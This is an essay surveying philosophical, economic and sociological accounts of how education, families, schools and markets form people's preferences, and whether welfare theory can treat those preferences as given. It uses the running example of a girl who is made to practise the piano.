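# Education, the formation of preferences, and whether preferences can be treated as given

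## What it means to treat preferences as given

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, such as tea above coffee or a quiet job above a well-paid one. Economists use people's preferences to explain what they buy, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Many philosophers go further and hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Such theories normally start with adults who already have their wants. But people pick up many of their wants from parents, teachers, friends and society, so these theories start from something other people helped to form. How much that matters depends a good deal on what a theorist means by taking preferences "as given".

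A girl's parents make her practise the piano every day, though she would rather be outside. She grows up loving it, and as an adult she would give up most other pleasures before she gave up playing. Albert and Hahnel give a similar example in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, in which childhood piano lessons make someone more likely to prefer classical concerts to rock concerts later on. The pianist's case is difficult for welfare economics, the part of economics that judges whether people are better or worse off, because the lessons changed the tastes by which she would now judge the lessons.

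### The basic terms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "she prefers Bach to silence" does not mean that Bach is better than silence. It is comparative because it involves two options, whereas a desire can have a single object. A desire is the attitude of wanting that underlies the ranking.

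Some writers, such as the economist Samuel Bowles, use "preferences" more broadly to mean whatever reasons for behaviour a person carries around with her, including values, habits and addictions as well as tastes. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) adds that a preference has to persist across situations, which helps in deciding whether one has changed. If the parents pay the girl for every hour at the keyboard and she practises more, they have changed her incentives, but they have changed her preferences only if she still sits down to play when the money stops.

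In modern economics, *utility* is a number that shows where an option ranks in a person's preferences. A utility function u assigns these numbers so that u(x) > u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. If the pianist prefers playing to watching television, playing can get a 2 and television a 1, but 50 and 3 would work just as well because only the order matters. Preferences can be represented this way only if they are consistent. If a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three numbers can represent her preferences. A dealer could charge her ten cents for each swap to a stamp she prefers and repeat the cycle indefinitely.

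According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once largely agreed that people decide by the quantity of pleasure they expect. Utility meant that pleasure, and a preference was just a consequence of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure and that social scientists should keep to the order of people's preferences. Frank Ramsey, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, later found ways to represent the strength of preferences in numbers too, but they built those numbers from preferences and not from pleasure. An economist who starts from preferences in this way has nothing more basic to appeal to when someone asks whether a person's preferences are good ones.

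*Revealed preference* is preference as an observer infers it from choices. A shopper who takes the pear when she could have had the apple at the same price reveals a preference for the pear. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to the mind. Most economists have not gone that far. Choices are evidence about preferences, but an observer has to know what the chooser believes to interpret them. Bowles points out that his own purchase of aspirin reflects an aversion to pain only if he also believes that aspirin relieves pain and that the little white object is aspirin.

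A *Pareto improvement* is a change that leaves at least one person better off by her own ranking and nobody worse off. Two children make one when they swap an apple for a pear and each prefers what the other had. Milton Friedman builds his account of markets on the same idea, arguing in *Price Theory* that no voluntary exchange will take place unless both sides benefit, since either can refuse it. We can judge the children's swap an improvement without deciding whether apples are better than pears, provided each child's ranking stays the same during the swap.

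According to the *desire theory of well-being*, the satisfaction of a person's wants is all that is good for her. If the pianist wants her old teacher to recover from an illness, and he recovers, her life goes better even if she never hears the news. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood 2014) sets out standard versions of the theory, which require only that the wanted thing happen, not that anyone feel satisfied. The main rivals, by the usual division in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, are hedonism, on which pleasure is what counts, and objective list theories, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

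Economists moved gradually towards the desire theory. Early in the twentieth century, A. C. Pigou still placed welfare in states of consciousness and measured it indirectly through people's desires, as expressed in money. Heathwood describes how later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the measure, so that satisfying a preference became what being better off consisted in, rather than a sign of it. This change matters for the pianist. If her wants are only evidence of what is good for her, a strange history might make them poor evidence. If satisfying them is her good, it is much less clear how their history could matter.

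### Why wants look like a good place to start

Friedman takes wants as given as part of a division of labour. In a passage that Albert and Hahnel quote, he grants that the assumption of fixed wants is an abstraction, leaves the formation of wants to psychologists, and has economists trace what follows from any given set of them. *Price Theory* uses the design of an engine to show why economists need a set of wants to start from. Building an engine with maximum horsepower from fixed amounts of iron and labour is a technical problem that an engineer can solve. Building the *best* engine, where weight and size count as well as power, is a different kind of problem, because physics cannot determine how much power is worth giving up to save a kilogram. Someone has to supply that trade-off. For Friedman, economics accepts it as given, and this separates the subject from psychology, which studies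 how preferences form, and from ethics, which evaluates them.

Friedman wrote that treating preferences as given is legitimate only so far as it helps economists understand and predict. Albert and Hahnel accept this test but think the assumption fails it when comparing whole economic systems, since different systems would produce people with different wants.

Lionel Robbins, a British economist of the generation before Friedman, had a more philosophical reason. His *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) defines the subject matter of economics as the use of scarce means that have alternative uses. Economists take people's valuations as given, whether those people are egoists, altruists, ascetics or sensualists, and leave the question of why they value what they do to psychologists or perhaps physiologists. Robbins accepted that wants have causes and can change. He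 remarked that a change in people's theological views might substantially alter the demand for herrings. But he thought the causes were too varied for anyone to expect to find laws in them.

Robbins also refused to judge tastes, because he saw disputes about ends as different from disputes about means. He imagined a committee made up of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. They would never sign a common report on the ethics of usury, but they might produce a majority report on the effects of state regulation of the discount rate, with Lenin perhaps dissenting. Robbins therefore thought economists should keep to questions on which agreement is possible. He was convinced that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment, but he held that if a society knows this and still thinks the result worth having, an economist has no business calling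 the policy uneconomical. The economist Herbert Gintis later criticised this stance.

Robbins took consumers' valuations as his starting point, but he did not defend them or give them any moral standing. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium", he wrote, meaning that showing an arrangement satisfies demand as fully as possible does not prove it is desirable. When the economist J. A. Hobson complained that this cut economics off from human values, Robbins replied that his procedure removed from economics any presumption that the valuations of the market-place are ethically respectable.

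People who do give wants a moral standing usually have in mind paternalism, or interference with someone's choices for her own good. John Harsanyi, an economist and utilitarian, stated the principle of "preference autonomy": in deciding what is good or bad for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences", as Heathwood quotes him. Part of the principle's appeal is political, since officials who claim to know what people ought to want have often been wrong and dangerous. Another part comes from an idea about well-being that Heathwood takes from the philosopher Peter Railton: what is good for a person must have some connection with what she would find attractive, at least if she were rational and aware. It is hard to believe that the pianist benefits from being given things that don't appeal to her and never will.

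Someone can accept the political part without accepting the part about well-being. A friend may think the pianist is ruining her health by practicing eight hours a day and still think it wrong to lock the piano. Both parts need some view about where preferences come from, according to the *Introduction* (2006) to a Royal Institute of Philosophy volume on preferences. Defenders of preference-based theories of well-being commonly want to exclude preferences that formed in the wrong way, so they need a standard for identifying them. Philosophers who believe in objective goods but also want to respect people's choices need one too, since they assume that the choices they respect do not rest on inauthentic preferences.

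Bowles wants economists to give up the assumption that policies leave preferences unchanged, but he acknowledges its merits. It reflects a sensible reluctance to engineer people's psychology and modesty about how little anyone knows. It also stops economists from explaining away any failed forecast by saying that tastes must have changed. Bowles denies only that the assumption is realistic.

### Hobbes's mushrooms

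Bowles opens his article with a sentence from Thomas Hobbes, who asks readers to think of men as if they had just "sprung out of the earth, and suddenly (like mushrooms), come to full maturity". Bowles sees this fiction behind most economics. Such men have complete wants from the start, without having had parents or teachers or having grown up in an economy.

Treating preferences as given leaves out how people come to have most of their tastes. Bowles quotes the psychologists Clark McCauley, Paul Rozin and Barry Schwartz, who list a few inborn likes and dislikes, such as a liking for sweet things and a dislike of pain and bitter tastes, and conclude that people acquire almost all the rest. The assumption also excludes policy questions such as what sort of people a school or a labour market tends to produce, because it treats everyone's preferences as already formed.

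Hobbes uses the mushroom image in *De Cive* for a different purpose. He is about to set out the ways in which one person can come to rule another (by contract, by capture in war, or by having children), and he wants to start with people who owe each other nothing yet. He makes no claim about where their tastes come from. In his notes to the first chapter, he even writes that man "is made fit for Society not by Nature, but by Education". When critics ask whether a son who kills his father in the state of nature does him no injury, Hobbes answers that a son is never in the state of nature, because from birth he is under the power of whoever protects him. By that reasoning, the mushroom image does not describe anyone who was once a child. Bowles's criticism is of the economists who used the image as if it covered wants, so it stands even if Hobbes did not make that mistake.

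The fiction is also useful because a mushroom man's wants are "given" in every sense people intend by the word. They have no history to investigate. No institution formed them, so an economist can judge any institution by them. And since no parent or teacher put them there, nobody can say that they are really someone else's. The wants of a person who grew up in a family can be given in one of these senses but not in another.

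### Three senses of "given"

A preference may be given in the sense of *unexplained*, meaning that the theorist starts from it and does not ask where it came from. Friedman and Robbins both treat preferences as given in this sense. As a way to divide up work, this is hard to fault, because a theorist can study how people act on their preferences without explaining how those preferences formed.

A preference may be given in the sense of *unaffected*, meaning that it stays the same whether or not the policy or institution under assessment goes ahead. Whether a preference is given in this sense depends on what is being assessed. A council deciding whether to run a late train from the concert hall can treat the pianist's love of music as fixed, since the train will hardly alter it, but a school board deciding whether to make piano lessons compulsory cannot. Economists call a preference *endogenous*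 when the institution they are judging changes it. Bowles argues that such preferences undermine both predictions about a policy and any coherent evaluation of it.

The damage to evaluation is easy to see with two options. Suppose that without lessons the girl would have ranked a life of football above a life of music, and that with lessons she ranks them the other way round. Write u₀ for her utility without lessons and u₁ for her utility with them:

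u₀(football) > u₀(music), but u₁(music) > u₁(football).

Suppose too that she ends up with music if she has the lessons and with football if she does not. The lessons then left her better off according to u₁ but worse off according to u₀. The definition of a Pareto improvement refers to "her own ranking", but she has two rankings. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker raised the general problem in 1971, in a passage that Albert and Hahnel reproduce. The standard theorems about market efficiency assume fixed tastes. Von Weizsäcker thought they would still hold if something outside the economy changed people's tastes, and he asked what happens to them when the economy itself changes those tastes.

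Finally, a preference may be given in the sense of being *authoritative*, meaning that it settles either what is good for the person or how other people ought to treat her. Harsanyi's principle is a claim of this kind, but Robbins made no such claim.

Anyone who knew the pianist's family can explain why she loves playing. Her lessons affected that love, so it cannot serve as a neutral measure of whether the lessons were a good idea. But neither fact gives a friend choosing her birthday present a reason to ignore it. For questions about how her life should go from here, her love of the piano looks as authoritative as anything else she wants.

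Conversely, a man may always have wanted to see his neighbour ruined. Even if nobody can explain this desire and no policy under consideration would change it, it has no authority over how others should treat the neighbour. Whether satisfying it would be good for the man is more contested. Heathwood notes that a desire theorist can accept that people may benefit from satisfying malicious desires, and criticise those desires on moral grounds instead.

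Knowing what caused a want does not settle how much authority the want has. Suppose a person's parents trained her to want something. That fact about the past does not by itself show that her want counts for less, which is a claim about what others should do or what would be good for her. The claim also needs a premise about which kinds of cause discredit a want, and evidence that a cause of that kind was at work. Learning is a weak candidate for such a cause, because it would make a taste for coffee less a person's own than the inborn dislike of bitterness she had to overcome to acquire it. A stronger candidate is the process behind what Jon Elster calls adaptive preferences, in which wants shift to fit what is available in a way the person does not control.

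## How teaching changes what a learner wants

The pianist first practiced because her parents insisted, but by adulthood she had come to want to play for its own sake. Philosophers of education explain this kind of change in several ways. They disagree, among other things, about how much of the new want was already there. The answer determines whether teaching can ever mean giving learners what they want.

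### Practice before pleasure

*Habituation* is learning to want and enjoy an activity by doing it repeatedly under guidance. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses examples from the crafts to explain how people acquire moral character. They become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, he writes, just as they become lyre-players by playing the lyre. Nature gives them only the capacity to form such habits. A stone lacks that capacity, so nobody could train it to rise, even by throwing it upwards ten thousand times. Playing the lyre also produces bad lyre-players, so a learner needs a teacher to make sure she repeats the right thing.

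Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts, which would be impossible if only just people could do them. He answers that a beginner can do the right thing without yet doing it in the right way, much as someone can produce a grammatical sentence by luck or at another person's prompting. To act as a just person does, she has to know what she is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a settled character. A boy who returns a borrowed toy because his father is watching has done a just act. The main thing he still lacks is the desire to give people back what is theirs.

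Aristotle treats pleasure in an action as the sign that a learner has come to want it. Someone who refuses a second helping is temperate if he is glad to refuse it, but still self-indulgent if he resents it. The right education therefore teaches the young to enjoy and dislike the right things, an idea Aristotle credits to Plato. A student with good habits already has the facts from which ethics starts, and does not at first need to know why they are true. Argument alone does little for people who live by their passions, because they have no conception of what is noble and truly pleasant, "since they have never tasted it".

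Aristotle says least about how a learner comes to enjoy what she practises. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on Learning to be Good*, offers an explanation. On his reading, a person may believe an act is noble because others have told her so, but she has not really learned it until she loves such acts, and then she enjoys doing them. Smith (1988) summarises this reading as the view that habituation gives the learner a kind of knowledge as well as a set of habits.

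It is easier to believe that practice makes people enjoy playing the lyre than that it makes them enjoy acting bravely. Players usually enjoy playing more as they improve, but a soldier who has learned to hold his position may never enjoy it. Aristotle partly accepts this. He writes that the brave man delights in standing his ground or at least is not pained by it, and that a hard way of life stops being painful once it is customary, a weaker claim than that it becomes pleasant. He also thinks that most people obey from fear of punishment and not from love of what is noble. Practice may therefore produce only obedience, and an observer may need years to tell whether the learner's wants have changed.

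### Standards the learner cannot yet judge by

R. S. Peters, the leading British philosopher of education in the 1960s, put the beginner's ignorance at the centre of his account. In an inaugural lecture at the University of London, published as *Education as initiation* (1964), he described education as bringing people into existing "modes of conduct and thought which have standards written into them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Education*, 2025). Mathematics has standards of proof, and piano playing has standards of phrasing, that existed long before any new pupil arrived. A beginner at the piano cannot hear whether a phrase is well shaped, so she cannot want to shape it well. Peters and his collaborator Paul Hirst compared such a child to a barbarian outside a citadel. In their account, as Smeyers relates it in *The entrepreneurial self and informal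 education* (2007), teachers have to lure her in and then skilfully introduce her to what the people inside know and value.

Peters also held that educated people care about their main activities for more than what those activities lead to. *A Critique of R. S. Peters' Justification of "Education"* lists this among his defining conditions. This makes education awkward to justify to the barbarian. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peters argued that further benefits could never fully justify education, but he had some doubt that its own rewards could either. Someone who does not yet feel those rewards has to take another person's word for them or start learning for some other reason.

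In *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, Alasdair MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever seven-year-old who has no particular wish to learn but badly wants candy. He offers the child fifty cents' worth of candy for playing once a week and another fifty cents' worth for winning, and he plays so that winning is difficult but possible. The child therefore plays to win, but as long as candy is the only reason for playing, the child has every reason to cheat if cheating will work. MacIntyre hopes the child will eventually find new reasons to play in the game itself, in its particular kind of analytical skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity. A child who cheats while playing for those reasons defeats only himself or herself, because cheating doesn't provide what the child now wants from the game.

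Bowles distinguished incentives from preferences by seeing whether a person carries on when the payment stops. MacIntyre's example suggests a test that works while the payment continues, which is to see whether the child cheats when left alone with the board. This test is imperfect, because a child may play fair out of honesty or fear of getting caught without caring about chess. But it helps distinguish caring about chess from enjoying beating people, a difference Bowles's test can miss because either could keep a child playing without the candy.

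MacIntyre calls goods such as candy, money and prestige *external* to chess because people can get them in other ways, whereas they can get *internal* goods only from chess or a game much like it. He argues that people can recognise internal goods only through the experience of taking part, so those without that experience are not competent to judge them. A newcomer therefore has to correct her preferences and tastes by the standards of the activity. MacIntyre writes that he would never have learned to appreciate Bartók's last quartets if he had not accepted, when he started listening to music, that he was unable to judge it. He allows that the standards are open to criticism and have changed over time, but holds that a beginner has to accept the best standards so far before she can understand what is wrong with them.

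None of this explains how the change happens. MacIntyre introduces the change with the words "so we may hope". Peters has a related difficulty. Cuypers (2015) quotes John White's complaint that Peters, like Kant, detaches reason from desire, and that this makes the idea of acting rationally obscure. If the girl can see that a phrase has a right shape, but seeing this is separate from wanting anything, we still do not know why she stays at the piano for another hour.

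### Wants that change as people pursue them

The American philosopher John Dewey comes closer to describing a mechanism. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939) he begins with impulses and habits, which people act on without thinking about what they want. A newborn cries on impulse, but once the child notices that crying brings an adult, it can cry in order to bring one. For Dewey, desire in the full sense appears when something gets in the way of what a person is doing, so that she has to think about what would put things right. The result she foresees and works towards is her *end-in-view*. After acting, she finds out what the result took to achieve and what else came with it, and she often ends up wanting something a little different.

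A girl learning the piano might start out just liking to bang the keys. She tries to pick out a song from the radio and fails, and now she wants to play that song, a more definite want than any she had before. To play it she has to practise the left hand on its own, which is so tedious that she nearly gives up, but she starts to notice that the left-hand part is a tune as well. The next piece she asks for has a better left-hand part. No step required her to want something she had no inkling of, but after a few hundred steps she wants things that would have meant nothing to her at the start.

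Dewey thought that people evaluate their ends and means together, and he used a comic tale of Charles Lamb's to show why. Villagers discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want the dish. The story is absurd because nobody who considered the loss of the house would want roast pork on those terms. Dewey's view conflicts with that of Robbins, who thought that inquiry could settle disputes about means but not about ends. If learning what an end requires can change whether a person wants it, inquiry can do more to change her wants than Robbins allowed. It may still leave some disagreements unsettled, since two people can consider the same consequences and go on wanting different things.

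Dewey would have objected to rewarding a child with candy for learning. In *Democracy and Education* (1916), he criticizes teachers who make dull material attractive by attaching an unrelated pleasure to it. He thinks a good teacher looks for a connection between the material and something the child is already trying to do. His account stays closer to the learner's present wants than any other in this section, but he treats those wants as a starting point. He writes in the same book that a child's native powers start education and limit it but do not supply its aims.

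### Reaching for a value one only half sees

Adults choose their lessons, as children rarely do, which raises the puzzle of why anyone would choose to acquire a want she does not have. The philosopher Agnes Callard has written the fullest recent treatment. Her *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* (2017) discusses values, which involve more than wants. To value opera, a person must believe it is good, respond to it emotionally, see it as giving her reasons to act, and feel that these responses are warranted.

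Callard contrasts two changes in her own life. While visiting relatives in Hungary, where every dish seemed to contain meat, she decided that her vegetarianism made her a bad guest and set about learning to enjoy meat. She already valued hospitality and knew exactly what the change was for. She calls this *self-cultivation*. In her early twenties, she also began a doctorate in classics, with only a vague idea that it would lead to a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome and speak Latin there. She only gradually began to see what was worth caring about and to feel grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts. She calls this *aspiration*, which means working to acquire a value for its own sake before one can properly appreciate it.

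Aspiration can look impossible. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018) Callard puts the philosophical problem as a dilemma. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she is only working out who she already was, and if it doesn't, she changes but does not change herself. Edna Ullmann-Margalit had found a similar difficulty in big decisions such as having a child or emigrating, where the person before the decision and the person after it reason from different preferences. She argued that any verdict on the decision arbitrarily favours one of them. The pianist's two rankings, with and without lessons, raise the same difficulty.

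Callard's solution is to explain the aspirant's actions by the value she is trying to reach, which guides her even though she grasps it only in part. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) she calls such reasons *proleptic*. Someone who acts on one is aware that her appreciation of the value is defective and feels the need to improve it. Bill, an invented example from the 2017 article, has never cared for classical music. He takes a class, buys a subscription to the symphony and listens to a piece every night before bed. He could say that he does it for the intrinsic value of music, but this would sound hollow because he does not appreciate that value yet.

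Callard argues from this that students are not consumers. A good consumer knows what she wants and what is on sale, and is satisfied when the two match, so if she goes out for milk she does not come home with magazines. Students go to college partly to find out what there is to want. Callard also rejects the opposite model, in which teachers know what is good for students and shape them accordingly. She thinks this model suits young children but insults adults. By that division, the pianist was not an aspirant at seven. Her parents understood the point of the lessons for her, and she practised out of obedience and for the occasional treat. She may have become an aspirant at fifteen, when she chose a sonata that was too hard for her because her teacher loved it.

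Ben Wolfson (2024) objects in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* that Callard's aspirants have no desire to do what they are doing, only an intellectual respect for it. The complaint seems fair in the case of Bill, Callard's music student, who is an oddly joyless listener. Most people who take up music already like some of it. But if Callard gave Bill a real liking for a few pieces, a critic could say that this liking explains everything that follows, and that his existing wants grew but he gained no new ones.

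### The argument from learning

These accounts support a common argument about what teachers can be doing when they teach someone to value an activity:

1. Some teaching aims to bring a learner to want an activity for its own sake.
2. To want an activity for its own sake, a person must have some grasp of what is good in it.
3. With some activities, a person can get that grasp only by taking part.
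4. So before she takes part, a learner cannot yet want such an activity for its own sake.
5. To serve someone's present wants is to bring about what she already wants.
6. So teaching someone to want such an activity for its own sake cannot consist in serving her present wants.

Premise 3 comes from MacIntyre, and Aristotle makes much the same point about morals when he remarks on people who have never tasted the noble. The conclusion does not apply to all teaching. A driving instructor, for example, serves a want the pupil had before she booked the lesson. Teaching also doesn't have to go against what a child wants. The chess teacher uses the child's love of candy, but a teacher who cared only about satisfying it could hand over the candy without teaching chess.

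Premises 2 and 3 are too absolute. A girl who has listened to her sister play every evening has some idea of what is good about playing, and may want to play before she has touched a key. Dewey's account suggests that understanding an activity and wanting to do it grow together gradually. The argument still works as a matter of degree. The less a learner can appreciate an activity beforehand, the less a teacher can rely on the learner's present wants to decide where the lessons should go. This weaker version still counts against treating a school as a shop, though much less so for a music school that admits only keen players.

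A defender of present wants might say that the student has a more general want, to acquire new wants, and that the college serves it. L. A. Paul suggests that such a higher-order preference could make a life-changing choice rational. Callard replies that it is an indiscriminate reason, because it supports emigrating just as well as having a child. It would also support the violin as well as the piano, so it doesn't help a teacher choose between them. A seven-year-old who wants to go outside probably has no such preference anyway.

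### Rousseau's natural child

Jean-Jacques Rousseau would have rejected the first step of the argument. His *Emile* (1762), which follows an imaginary boy and his tutor from infancy to marriage, opens with the claim that everything is good as it leaves its maker's hands and degenerates in human ones. Rousseau thought that children's natural wants are few and sound, and that adults spoil children by teaching them to want rank, luxury and admiration. A good educator therefore keeps the boy away from society and lets him learn from things, so that he learns whatever he finds he needs. According to Smeyers, later child-centred educators described the teacher as a gardener protecting a plant, or as someone who helps the child get what she really wants. On this view, teaching children to want what they do not already want harms them.

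Rousseau gives a good example of teaching that serves a want the learner already has. Emile receives notes inviting him to dinners and boat trips, but nobody is free to read them to him in time. He misses out, and soon wants to learn to read. He learns the skill as a means to something he already wanted, so he needs no proleptic reasons.

Other episodes in *Emile* fit the theory less well. Rousseau describes getting a lazy boy to run by holding races with cakes as prizes. The boy began practising in secret, and once he was used to winning, he often shared the cake with the losers. He seems to have stopped running for the cake, much as MacIntyre's chess player, two centuries later, stops playing for candy. But Rousseau had also laid out courses of different lengths so that he could more or less decide who won. He advises tutors that the pupil should do only what he wants, but should want only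 what the tutor wants him to do. A tutor who follows this advice shapes the pupil's wants and hides it from him, so we cannot infer from Emile's contentment what an unshaped child would want.

Peters and Robert Dearden, another British philosopher of education, admired child-centred teachers for respecting children's individuality but doubted that they left children's wants alone. According to Smeyers, they argued that talk of natural growth and children's needs conceals judgements about what is valuable, and that much of what a future adult has to learn is conceptual and therefore social in origin. Dewey had made a similar point using the example of language. Babies babble without instruction, but they don't learn a language such as French by babbling alone. The people who talk to a child affect which language she will speak and probably what she finds worth talking about.

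Rousseau's worry about corruption is harder to dismiss. The six steps apply equally to teaching music and teaching snobbery. A child can practise looking down on people under guidance, come to enjoy it, and find satisfactions in it that outsiders don't appreciate. If newcomers are not competent to judge, as MacIntyre claims, the problem is worse, because the learner has to trust people she cannot check. Shaping is unavoidable, but that does not settle whether a particular instance of it is permissible.

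### Discovering a want or acquiring one

A more modest objection is that learners may never acquire new wants of the relevant kind and may only discover means to old ones. On this view, the chess child always wanted to stretch his or her mind, the pianist always wanted to lose herself in something beautiful, and lessons showed them how. Callard imagines a stubborn critic of this sort, who says that some weak early appreciation of classics explains her later love of it, just as her hospitality explains her eating meat.

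Callard replies with students who arrive at university without having heard of philosophy and leave caring about it. They did not start with even a weak appreciation of philosophy, so the critic must appeal to a more general want, like curiosity or the wish to do something with one's life. Callard thinks such wants are too general to explain the result. The philosopher David Schmidtz describes Kate, who wants to do something with her life and settles on becoming a surgeon. If Kate picked surgery at random, the choice was hardly her own work. If she picked it because it would satisfy other desires, she wants surgery only as a means. Callard prefers to say that Kate gradually learned what is good about medicine. Callard's reply shows that a vague want cannot by itself explain a specific one, but it does not rule out that Kate had an unnoticed specific leaning all along, such as a fascination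 with bodies.

The difference between the two descriptions can be stated exactly. Suppose v ranks the experiences a person might have, and b(x) is the experience she expects activity x to give her. Before her lessons, the girl prefers football:

v(b(football)) > v(b(music)).

If a learner *discovers* a want, the value she places on each experience, v, stays the same, and the lessons correct her expectations, b, so that she comes to prefer music. If she *acquires* a want, v itself changes, and she would rank even the same two experiences differently from before. A beginner who expects to find playing the piano clumsy and dull is right, but lessons also change her fingers and her ear, and therefore what playing is like for her.

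Some evidence would help show whether lessons revealed a want the learner already had or gave her a new one. A discovered want should respond to information or a first taste. Someone who loves mango the first time she tries it has learned something about herself, whereas someone who needs four years of lessons has more likely changed. A want that was there all along should also leave traces when it goes unsatisfied. If the girl had grown up playing football, felt that something was missing, and then found a chance concert a relief, we would have reason to say that she had wanted music before she knew it. If she would have been just as happy with football for life, we have reason to say that the lessons gave her the want. If the pianist is offered another absorbing and beautiful pursuit that is easier on her wrists and refuses it, she no longer wants the piano merely as a means to absorption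 and beauty, though her refusal does not by itself show when that began.

None of these tests is decisive, and a determined critic can always describe the original want more abstractly until it fits whatever the learner ends up loving. But the claim can't then be used to predict anything, because a want for "whatever will turn out to fulfil me" would have fitted the footballer's life equally well. Many real cases probably lie in between, where the learner had some early liking that the lessons enlarged and redirected.

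Even if the critic is right about the pianist, her parents could not have found out what to teach her by consulting her preferences. At seven she sincerely preferred going outside to playing the piano. Neither her parents nor an economist could have told whether she had a hidden desire for music or had not yet developed one.

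## How families, schools and markets pass on wants

The pianist's parents chose her lessons, but they were following a custom common among families like theirs. In another country or century, she might have learned to love weaving or reciting scripture. Sociologists and economists have tried to explain why whole groups of people come to want similar things. They use the term *socialisation* for the process by which a society passes its habits, values and wants to new members, deliberately or not. Their theories are claims about causes, so each needs an account of how the cause works and some evidence that it does.

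### Durkheim on creating and limiting wants

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim defined education as a "methodical socialization of the young". In *Education and Sociology* (1922), he divided each person into an individual being, made up of mental states that concern only her own life, and a social being, made up of the beliefs, habits and feelings of the groups she belongs to. An infant has only the individual being and some vague inherited tendencies, so education has to create the social being, which includes giving her new wants. Durkheim thought, for example, that people have no natural appetite for science. Early societies forbade free inquiry because it threatened the traditions they depended on. People came to want science only when social life had become too complicated to manage without it.

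Durkheim thought parents had little freedom to choose how to raise their children. He warned that a child brought up on ideas that are too old-fashioned or too advanced will not be able to live in harmony with his peers as an adult. Parents who foresee this have a reason to raise their children much as their neighbours do, which helps explain how a custom can last without anyone enforcing it.

Durkheim's earlier book *Suicide* (1897) discusses how much people want. An animal stops wanting once its body has what it needs, but Durkheim found nothing in human nature that limits the desire for comfort or luxury. People with unlimited desires can never satisfy them and are bound to be unhappy. They will accept a limit only from an authority they respect, and he thought only society had this authority. Public opinion attaches a rough standard of living to each occupation. A workman knows how well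 a man like him can hope to live, and he is content with that as long as he thinks people get their positions fairly.

If Durkheim is right, a sudden change in people's circumstances should upset these limits even when it makes them richer. He tested this with suicide statistics. In Vienna, suicides rose from 141 in 1872 to 216 in 1874, after a financial crash. He argued that poverty could not explain the rise, because suicides also rose in good times. In Italy, trade and wages grew quickly after unification in 1870, and the suicide rate rose from 29 per million in 1864–70 to 40.6 in 1877. He thought people in trade and industry were always in this unsettled state, because they could now hope to sell to the whole world and neither religion nor the old trade associations limited what they wanted.

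The figures fit Durkheim's theory, but he never measured what anybody wanted. He inferred from the number of suicides that desires had outgrown their limits, but a boom can make people unhappy in other ways, for instance by drawing them to cities where they know nobody. He also writes of "society" as if it were a person who sets limits and awakens desires. Parents, teachers and neighbours have to do this, and his statistics show little about how they do it.

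### Bourdieu on liking what one can have

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu paid more attention to how people absorb the limits they live under. He called the lasting dispositions that people acquire from the conditions in which they grow up *habitus*. A child in a poor family learns from daily experience what is possible for people like her. Without anyone having to forbid her anything, she comes to like filling food and hard-wearing clothes, and may find more expensive tastes pretentious. In *Distinction* (1979), his study of French tastes, Bourdieu found that manual workers tended to choose *The Blue Danube* from a list of musical works, while university teachers were much more likely to choose Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*. He thought these choices reflected social position, though each group would have called them personal taste.

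Durkheim's workman knows there is a limit and thinks it fair, whereas someone with Bourdieu's habitus may not notice a limit at all. The theories therefore suggest different outcomes when a poor man wins the lottery. Durkheim would expect his desires to run out of control, while Bourdieu would expect him to keep buying the same food, at least for a while. Researchers cannot decide between the theories with a survey of tastes by class. Such a survey cannot even show that early conditions formed the tastes, because a manual worker's present income and friends might explain his choice of music just as well. Researchers would need to follow people whose position changed after childhood.

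### School as practice for work

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argued in *Schooling in Capitalist America* (1976) that relationships within American schools correspond to relationships at work. A pupil arrives on time, does tasks that someone else has set, and gets a grade for them. Years later she does the same for a wage. Bowles and Gintis thought this routine taught pupils to fit into a company hierarchy without complaint, whatever the lessons were about.

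One piece of evidence is that people with more schooling earn more, even when economists compare people with similar scores on tests of cognitive skill. The gap is only modestly smaller in these comparisons, so improved thinking seems to explain only part of it. Bowles and Gintis later suggested that school also makes people more patient, less averse to effort and more cooperative with those in charge. Employers would pay for these traits, and at least the first two are preferences in Bowles's broad sense.

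Bowles describes two studies from the early 1970s that looked at such traits directly. Richard Edwards had workers rate one another's personalities and compared the results with their supervisors' ratings. Peter Meyer used the same personality measures to predict high-school pupils' grades, allowing for their test scores. Supervisors gave high ratings to workers whose colleagues found them dependable, punctual and persevering, and low ratings to those described as creative or independent. The pupils' grades followed virtually the same pattern.

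These findings support the claim that teachers and employers reward the same traits, but they don't show whether schools produce those traits. A girl who was punctual at five may get good grades at fifteen and good reviews at thirty without school having changed her. Bowles concedes that nobody knows whether schools produce these traits.

The form of the explanation is also a problem. Bowles and Gintis wrote that dominant elites use schooling to reproduce the hierarchy of work in people's minds. Obedient school-leavers may well be useful to employers, but that alone doesn't explain why schools produce them. An explanation of this kind, which philosophers call *functional*, must also show how a practice's usefulness keeps it going. Bowles and Gintis did part of this in their history of American schools, in which business owners usually got their way in conflicts over education, though rarely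 without opposition. That could explain why schools have the routines they do, but not how those routines change a pupil's motives. In *Schooling in Capitalist America Revisited* (2002), they acknowledge that their first book did not explore this second question.

### Bowles's five channels

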